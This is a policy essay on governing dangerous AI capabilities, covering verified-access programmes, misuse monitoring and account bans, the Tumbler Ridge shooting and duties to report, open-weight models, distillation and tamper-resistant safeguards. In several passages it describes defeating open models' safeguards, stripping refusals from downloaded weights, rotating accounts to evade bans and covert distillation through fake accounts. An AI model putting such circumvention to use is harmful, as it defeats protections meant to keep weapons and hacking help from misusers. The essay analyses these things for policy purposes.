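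Verification keeps out anonymous novices and ties each account to someone with a job and a reputation to lose. How much this reduces the risk depends on the alternative. Suppose verification turns away 90% of malicious applicants, and the unlocked abilities make a malicious user ten times as likely to succeed. If the expected number of successes is 1 with the abilities locked for everyone, it is 10 with them open to everyone and 1.9 with verified access (0.9 from the applicants turned away and 1 from those who pass). Verified access is then much safer than open release but nearly twice as dangerous as no release. The risk from verified access could be higher than in this example, because the malicious people most likely to pass are trained scientists, who may also gain the most from the abilities.

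The phrase "the only safe way" is therefore too strong. Trusted access is a compromise that makes sense if the research it allows is worth the added risk. Anthropic recommends keeping filters on the highest-risk material and using trusted access alongside them, which is more moderate than the phrase suggests.

### One model with two names

Anthropic's current frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are an example. Released in November 2026, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Fable, but flagged questions usually go to a weaker model, as with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this is Claude Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Users have to apply for Mythos, which answers more of these questions itself.

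Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one benchmark of scientific research tasks, so Fable's stricter safeguards made almost no difference there. But a general science benchmark may contain few of the questions that the filters block. Anthropic published a protein design score for Mythos (85.1%) but not for Fable, so a biologist can't tell from these results how much Fable's safeguards would hinder their work.

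Companies tried restricted access in cybersecurity first. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 partners responsible for critical infrastructure, under the name Project Glasswing. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

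### Applying for access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the most detailed of these schemes. An organisation applies once for all its staff. It gives details of itself and the person applying, describes its security work and confirms that it has certain protections. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. There are three levels of access, and individuals can get only the lowest, Defense Access. The next is Red Team Access, named after the teams that test a system by attacking it with permission. For the highest, Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in depth.

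Many defenders don't need to apply for trusted access, because the public models already help them find flaws in their own code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. The programme mainly loosens the filters for work that looks more like an attack, such as analysing malicious software or checking whether a flaw is exploitable. George Liu, who was already enrolled in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, describes applying in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* and calls the two programmes similar.

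For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company was setting up access to Mythos-class models in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

OpenAI has two levels of access for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the first, which lets vetted organisations use its general models for approved work, from vaccine development to supervised teaching. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The second is a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences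 research* (2026) reports that the model launched in April as a preview for selected business customers that worked on improving human health and had strong security and governance. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

Approved users remain under supervision. Anthropic's usage rules apply to members of its cybersecurity programme, and the company can narrow or withdraw their access. Members may use the models on their own organisation's systems, but they need separate approval to do security work for customers, and those customers may receive only the finished results. OpenAI's biology customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

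Anthropic also requires members of the cybersecurity programme to let it store their conversations, and by default a human can review those that its software flags. Some customers with an existing exemption can continue without storage until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data in the customer's own cloud. This exception is in tension with the threat report, which lists stored data among the requirements for safe access.

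### Who is left out

Large companies can meet these requirements much more easily than small laboratories can. In its biology terms, OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders and a named person responsible for monitoring them. A drug company has a department for this, but a three-person university group in a poor country may have only one overworked administrator.

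*Mythos the rise of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that biology "should not be limited to the companies that can pay for it" and suggests that outsiders could contribute treatments for rare diseases, for example. King warns more generally that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power. If the strongest models speed up research as much as their makers hope, the laboratories that get access first will publish first, win the next grants, and extend their lead.

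The companies have responded partly with subsidies. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes free access to GPT-Rosalind for selected developers and government partners who work on pandemic preparedness. Anthropic offers academic laboratories discounted plans and credits of up to $50,000 per project, though when it announced them, researchers in biology and chemistry were still generally limited to Opus models. Subsidies help only laboratories that have passed the checks but can't afford access. A laboratory that can't pass the checks would gain more from a university or hospital network willing to handle the security requirements for many small groups at once.

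Trusted access also excludes whole countries. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that lists of sanctioned countries often do not match actual threats. A cancer researcher in an excluded country cannot get access even with honest intentions, while a malicious scientist in a permitted country can apply.

### Who decides

These programmes give private companies considerable power over who may do which science. OpenAI can suspend a biology customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, and the programme's terms include no appeal process. A suspension could end a two-year project that a laboratory has built around a model.

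Anthropic now also has a stake in the field. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes its partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and the start of its own drug discovery, including programmes for rare forms of muscular dystrophy in children. The company may therefore have to decide whether its own or its partners' competitors can use its best model. Nothing suggests that it has abused this position, but a refused applicant has no good way to check.

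Outsiders also struggle to assess the risk judgements behind the restrictions. Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological danger on poor public evidence, and that this could lead to harsh regulation and slow progress on new treatments. *Review of the CB risk determination* raises the concern that the danger may be greater than Anthropic thinks, but makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

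One reply is that companies have always chosen their customers, and that science already has gatekeepers in its funders, journals and ethics committees. But a scientist turned down by one journal can try dozens of others, whereas only a few companies have frontier models. Governments could make some of the decisions, as the US government already does in part for Anthropic's highest level of cybersecurity access. Decisions made by the US government would be more accountable to American voters, but hardly more accountable to a virologist in Brazil. Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and an independent appeal would help applicants everywhere, whoever makes the first decision.

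### What verification misses

Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check of identity, affiliation and expertise. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that vetting may not reliably predict what someone will do later. OpenAI's requirements therefore put some of the responsibility on the institution, which can review who has access and split sensitive duties so that no one can do everything alone. These measures make misuse riskier for an insider, but they are least useful when the harmful project looks like the insider's normal work.

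An institution's assurances offer little protection when the institution itself is involved in the misuse. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could vouch for its scientists with genuine documents from a real institute. In its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic tries to allow for this by considering whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and by taking more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

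This leaves an American company to decide which foreign governments to trust, and scientists abroad may reasonably find that unfair. But a system that accepted every government's word would have accepted false assurances from the Soviet Union.

Unverified people can also get access to verified accounts by stealing, borrowing or buying them. If an organisation has 500 approved users and each account has a 0.1% chance a year of reaching an outsider, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Anthropic is responding by requiring members with Defense Access to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. API keys are long passwords that let software connect to a model, and anyone who copies one can use it. Resale by a dishonest member is harder to stop, and detecting it depends largely on noticing that several people seem to be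 using one account.

### Better credentials

Each developer now checks applicants itself, which is slow for everyone and hardest on small laboratories. AI companies could instead accept a shared credential like the one developed for human genetics. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, has developed a digital "passport" that carries statements from institutions about a researcher's affiliation and permissions, so that different databases can rely on the same check.

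Such a credential would be more useful if it covered a project as well as a person. Proof that someone is a virologist doesn't show what they plan to do. A safety committee's approval of a specific project for a fixed period doesn't prove good intentions either, but it means that people who know the laboratory have considered the work. It also lets the developer compare the user's requests with the approved plan and notice if they depart far from it.

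Privacy is a harder problem, because identity checks can exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on credentials that let people prove one fact about themselves, such as their employment at an accredited laboratory, without giving their name. A researcher could have a fixed pseudonym with each company, so that the company could follow one user's conversations over time, and an independent body could reveal the name under agreed conditions. But if the pseudonym differed from company to company, someone excluded by one could start again at another. Companies would need a way to share exclusions without sharing every user's history.

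Shared standards matter for a similar reason. The platform behind the first blocked grant application began sending another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so a strict developer may lose traffic to a laxer one. Developers could agree on minimum checks for each level of access and have outsiders test them with invented applicants. Developers could also publish how many false applicants got in, how many honest ones they turned away, and how long people waited, broken down by country and size of institution.

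The benefits of the less restricted models need measuring too. A company that cannot admit every qualified laboratory at once could choose the first group by lottery and compare that group's progress with that of the laboratories still waiting.

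## Watching for misuse and telling the authorities

Developers do not verify most of their users, and a verified user can still misuse a model. They therefore also review how people have used their models. If they find misuse, they may close the account, warn another company or call the police.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from detection software, staff, partners and public information. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report from tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI.

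Investigators then read the activity as a whole, because a single request may look ordinary. One purchasing manager in Moscow had Claude draft price enquiries and tender documents and look up suppliers, which is routine work for that job. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a superior, and these described a plan to get European goods into Russia despite trade controls.

Attribution means working out who is behind an account. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. Another user tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, and Anthropic judged with only low confidence that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it. A company can ban a user for breaking its rules without knowing who they are. But attribution affects whom the company can safely tell,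 since a tip about a police unit that spies on dissidents should not go to that unit's own government.

After a ban, Anthropic uses what it learned to improve its filters and shares some of the details. For example, it gave information about the dating apps to Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

OpenAI and Google also ban accounts and publish selected cases. OpenAI's February 2026 report described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a progress report to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Google's reports draw on records from its Gemini models and on its analysts' research into hacking groups and malware across the internet. The analysts have found malware that sends requests to Gemini while it runs. All three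 companies choose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from their reports which company catches the most misuse.

### Whether bans work

A ban works best against an operation that still depends on the model and can't easily get a new account. Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance firm while its product was in a pilot stage, and found no evidence that the firm had used the later stages against real targets.

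Many banned users come back. The operator of the platform that served virologists regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks was developing the platform under new identities. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

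How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly the company notices a returning user. If detection takes 30 days and the user needs three days to get a new account, the user has access 91% of the time. That would fall to 50% if detection took three days, or if getting a new account took 30. Anthropic tries to speed up detection by looking for familiar patterns of behaviour, which may stay the same when a user changes names.

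Some bans come too late. A consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs a local model on local computers, so the ban interrupted the consultant's engineering work but not the surveillance. In Yemen, a group developing guided weapons had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

Criminals also use access stolen from honest customers. One political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign this way, and the activity appeared to come from the account owners. Closing a hijacked account also cuts off its owner, so the company has to contact the victim and replace the stolen credentials.

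Sharing information can make it harder for a banned user to move to another company. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its service led Anthropic to an operation mass-producing political posts in Kenya. But companies can't count the returning users they fail to notice, so nobody knows how often bans fail.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

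Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), software flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

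The attacker then opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A conversation can now justify a report even if the user does not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

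What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company confirmed its staff had considered a referral. Fortune (2026) reported that the parents of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported seven more suits in San Francisco in April, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product.

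Thirty people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part.

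The two accounts conflict over who decided and why, but perhaps less over the danger. A threat can be credible without being imminent, so investigators could have found the threat credible while the company concluded that it did not meet the company's standard.

Chatbot records have also come to light after other attacks. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT beforehand. That June, US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had consulted an AI chat program. Bond reports that Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

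These cases show that some attackers reveal something to a chatbot, but not how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, because those conversations rarely become public.

### What therapists and banks must report

Therapists have faced a similar problem for decades. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, a murdered student, had brought the case. Many US states now impose such a duty, while others only permit a warning. In Canada, the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Smith v. Jones* allows professionals to break confidentiality when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury.

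By that standard, OpenAI's old threshold was not unusually high. But a therapist knows who the patient is and can ask what a remark meant. A therapist who decides that a danger is not yet imminent will also usually keep seeing the patient and can watch for changes. OpenAI closed the account and so lost its best chance of noticing if the danger grew. Continuing to serve a user who may be planning violence is also risky, though a company could limit what the model will discuss while staff monitor the account.

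A duty to warn can also discourage people from seeking help. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients confided less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Differences between states could have other causes, so one study doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that reporting more threats may not reduce violence.

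Banks are closer in scale to AI companies. They use software to scan millions of accounts, and staff review what it flags. US banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, usually within 30 days and without telling the customer. The reports go to a specialised agency instead of the local police, and the law protects banks from lawsuits over them.

The comparison with banks is weaker in other ways. Banks have to check their customers' identities. A transfer is also something the customer has done, whereas a violent message may be fiction, anger or a question about the news. A 30-day reporting deadline may be reasonable for money laundering but is too long for an attack planned for tomorrow.

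Because banks fear being punished for reporting too little, they file many reports that lead to no follow-up from law enforcement. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the US government's 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules, a median of about 4% of banks' reports led to a follow-up.

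### Reporting early or waiting

The main argument for reporting early is that a company sees only part of a person's life. Police may know about earlier calls to the house or a gun in the family, which could make an ambiguous conversation much more worrying. A company that waits for proof of an imminent attack may also wait too long, since an attacker may not tell a chatbot the date. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, because the only people examining their safety systems also profit from them.

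The main argument for waiting is that alarming messages are far more common than attacks. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Most people in distress are no danger to others, but the figure shows how many difficult conversations reviewers might face.

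Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 50 will attempt an attack this year. If the company reports 80% of the attackers and one in 100,000 of everyone else, police receive 40 useful reports and about 5,000 false ones. If they can stop a quarter of the attacks reported to them, they prevent ten attacks and make about 500 enquiries for each one prevented.

Many people would accept that if an enquiry meant a phone call or a quiet visit from someone with mental health training, but perhaps not if armed officers came to the door of a teenager who had been writing a horror story. The rarity of attacks is therefore a better reason to handle reports carefully than to make almost none. Companies could send less urgent cases to a specialised agency, much as banks do, and call the police directly only when someone may be in immediate danger.

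Such a system would be dangerous under a government that treats dissent as a threat. Anthropic found a Chinese state security bureau using Claude to prepare daily reports that linked Uyghur advocacy to terrorism. An Iranian organisation that used Claude claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. Either government could demand chatbot conversations and describe this as a measure against violence. A company can refuse to operate in such a country, but one that does operate there may struggle to explain why it reports threats to Canadian police and not to local police.

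Early reporting may also push people towards services that keep no records, including models run on their own computers. The most careful attackers would probably leave first, but not all attackers are careful. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to the same service after a ban. The greater loss might be that frightened or angry people stop confiding in a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help.

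Canada's government has proposed making chatbot companies' practices for reporting to police public, without requiring them to report. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34*, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot operators to take measures for crisis situations and submit a safety plan to a new commission. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, operators would have to describe any procedures for alerting police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they alert them. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* confirms that the plan does not itself create a duty to report. But the commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

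British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Others think it goes too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in The Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and large fines would encourage companies to sacrifice users' privacy. The maximum administrative penalty is $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (DLA Piper, 2026). The banks' experience makes the privacy concern plausible, although publishing the number of reports would at least let outsiders see whether companies were reporting too much.

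The bill defines a chatbot as a publicly accessible system that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT would probably qualify, but a specialised coding agent might not. *Bill C-34* (2026), a Department of Justice Canada statement, lists protection from unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill may affect.

### Promises to keep no data

A company can report only the misuse it knows about, and some companies promise certain customers that they will keep almost none of their data. Under a "zero data retention" agreement, the provider does not store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms may want this to protect patients' records and clients' secrets.

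An ordinary promise to delete data is less secure than an agreement not to store it. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The order lasted until September and did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements. Data that a company never stored also can't leak in a break-in, and a government can't demand it later.

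A filter can still work under a zero-retention agreement, because it scans the text as it passes through. But investigators can't review earlier conversations, connect them to other accounts or reconsider an old decision. The platform for virologists used a zero-retention service, and its users kept using Claude through such services after Anthropic banned the operator.

Records also matter if a company changes its standards. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon said OpenAI would recheck earlier flagged cases under its new criteria and report any that met them. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI could recheck only the conversations it had kept, and a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the June 2025 conversations about seven months before the attack.

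One compromise is to keep only the conversations that a filter flags. If it flags one in 1,000, the company can delete the other 999, and the customer gives up much less privacy. The stored conversations would still need strict limits on who could read them and for how long. This approach would help most with openly violent or dangerous messages, and much less with misuse spread over many ordinary requests. If a filter had checked the Moscow purchasing manager's price enquiries one at a time, it would probably have flagged none of them, and the company could have deleted them all.

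## Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on computers the developer doesn't control. The developer can no longer monitor these users, ban them or screen their requests with its classifiers. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can stop distributing the model but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

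Some leading open-weight models refuse very little. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the next version's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never defeated those of the Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Refusals in an open model mainly affect impulsive or unskilled people who use it without modifying it.

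### The size of the gap

The danger also depends on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

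This lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, so the lag has not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026.

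Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, using slightly older models. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

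All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the best closed models are further ahead than the figures suggest.

### What the lag buys defenders

Defenders can use the lag to repair systems before everyone has the same tools. The defenders who received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly good at building complete attacks by itself, came out about four months later, in August.

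How much the lag helps an organisation depends on how fast it repairs flaws. Suppose it takes 60 days on average to find, fix and install a repair, with the same chance of finishing on each day that the flaw remains. About 4% of its flaws would remain after a lag of 195 days, and 21% after 93 days. A hospital that takes two years on average would still have 77% of its flaws after 195 days and 88% after 93 days, so even the longer lag would hardly help it.

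Publishing a security fix can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use a published fix to work out how to attack people who had not yet received the update. Finding flaws before attackers do therefore helps much less if updates reach users slowly.

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking. A delay of a few months helps defenders less in biology than in hacking. Even the Covid-19 vaccine, which was developed in record time, took longer than that, and its makers already knew which virus they were fighting.

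### Copying closed models

Copying may be one reason the lag is so short. Companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. In its September threat report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies (Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax) of covertly distilling Claude through fake accounts and resellers.

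In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of the companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. The September report attributes about 190 million more exchanges to five of the companies, including 151 million to Alibaba. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

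Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's answers gains Claude's abilities but not its safeguards. This is plausible, because a collection of answers about coding contains few refusals about weapons. Anthropic also says that in its experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. It published no figures for these experiments, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect is.

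Safeguards on a model can make its abilities harder to copy. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when Fable's filters spoiled the results, and turned to models it thought were less protected.

The companies have said little in public. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) covers a July claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it. Anthropic's later account of Moonshot's activity mainly concerns Anthropic's Opus models, so it does not confirm the claim about Fable. When Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered an earlier accusation in June, Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

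China's government has replied more fully. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry called the technique common and neutral and threatened countermeasures in September, after three US agencies warned about Chinese distillation. Both statements came before Anthropic's September report. Saying that others also distil models does not answer the allegation about fake accounts, which Anthropic had been making since February.

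It is unclear how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from copying. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes researchers who credit Moonshot with real innovations, and one engineer who thinks worries about distillation are largely overblown. If they are right, open models could still catch up within months even if American companies stopped all the copying.

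### The argument for holding weights back

People who favor restricting release argue that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back one that others have downloaded. They also assume that a frontier model might let some people do serious harm they could not otherwise do, and that a delay gives developers time to learn more about this danger or defenders time to prepare for it. They conclude that a developer should wait if the possible harm is large enough compared with the benefits lost in the meantime.

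Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and six more months of testing would reveal the problem half the time. Waiting would then reduce the expected loss by $2.5 billion, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model after three months, most of the gain disappears, because waiting only postpones the disaster.

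Events in 2026 strengthened the premise about dangerous abilities, most clearly for hacking and less directly for biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help some non-experts make a known weapon. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched the overall score of Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1. That score does not measure biology, and Kimi may be much weaker there, but the match is a good reason to test Kimi's abilities in biology.

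The same events weakened the assumption that one developer's caution can keep an ability from spreading. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private, but about four months later people could download a model with comparable hacking skills. This supports an agreement among developers or governments more than it supports one company acting alone.

### The argument for release

Supporters of open weights reply that releasing them adds little risk, since people who want to misuse AI already have other models and tools. They also argue that independent researchers need weights to study how models work and fail, that free models keep prices down, and that it is dangerous for a few companies or governments to control the most powerful AI. They conclude that restricting open weights would give up large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a small added risk.

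The claim that releasing an open model adds little marginal risk is now weak for the most capable open model. According to Fasano and colleagues, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged in September that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, so its release gave attackers capabilities they could not previously download. The claim is much stronger for a later model that only matches GLM-5.3. Few published misuse cases involve open models, but most published cases come from AI companies' reports on their own services.

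The case for independent research has become stronger. Ament and colleagues could study attacks on unpatched software without asking Z.ai's permission. Testers of closed models depend on the developer's cooperation, and Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest model before release. Companies could meet some of this need by giving trusted researchers private access, but they can refuse it to their critics.

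Open models also compete commercially with closed ones. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, finds that the best open model came within three points of the leading closed one on a general index, at 60% of the price. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes an observer who thinks American chief executives lobby against open weights because they fear a rival. This possible motive is a reason to check the executives' safety claims carefully, but it does not make the claims false.

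Moonshot has commercial motives too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model for their own customers, which spread it further than Moonshot could have alone.

The worry about concentrated power gained support when US export controls temporarily curbed foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the same Financial Times report. A hospital or university abroad that already had an open model could have kept using it. But open weights spread power less widely than the name suggests, because only a few rich companies can train such models and the largest need more hardware than most people can afford. The hardware requirement also slows lone criminals, but not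 for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the group's August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

Many of the benefits of open models do not require frontier models. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants offline. A rule that applied only to the few most capable models would not affect these. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

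### Safeguards that survive a download

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to make the model safe without relying on monitoring its use, for example by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues built a multi-stage filter to find text about dual-use biology, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either the filtered data or the full data. The models trained on the filtered data knew much less of the biology that the researchers used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

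The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted this well for up to 10,000 rounds of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of 2,000 books. Models protected by existing methods, which developers apply after the main training, had resisted less than a tenth as much training.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt or the model retrieved it with a search tool. This limit matters more now that agents routinely search the web. Their models were also very small by current standards. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, 160 times as many, and a larger model may be better at inferring what was filtered out of its training data. Filtering is much less promising in cybersecurity, because a model that learns to find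 and repair flaws also learns most of what it needs to exploit them.

Filters also let some hazardous text through. To deal with this, Igor Shilov and colleagues described a method in December 2025 that steers the unwanted knowledge into one part of the model during training, then deletes that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after a common method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. They used small models and general biology from Wikipedia, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

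Developers can also train a model to resist later alteration. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that survived hundreds of rounds of retraining, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues soon found that such protection could fail under slightly different conditions. Attackers have a lasting advantage because anyone with a copy of the model can keep trying in private. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Resistance to alteration may also frustrate honest users, many of whom want open weights so that they can adapt the model.

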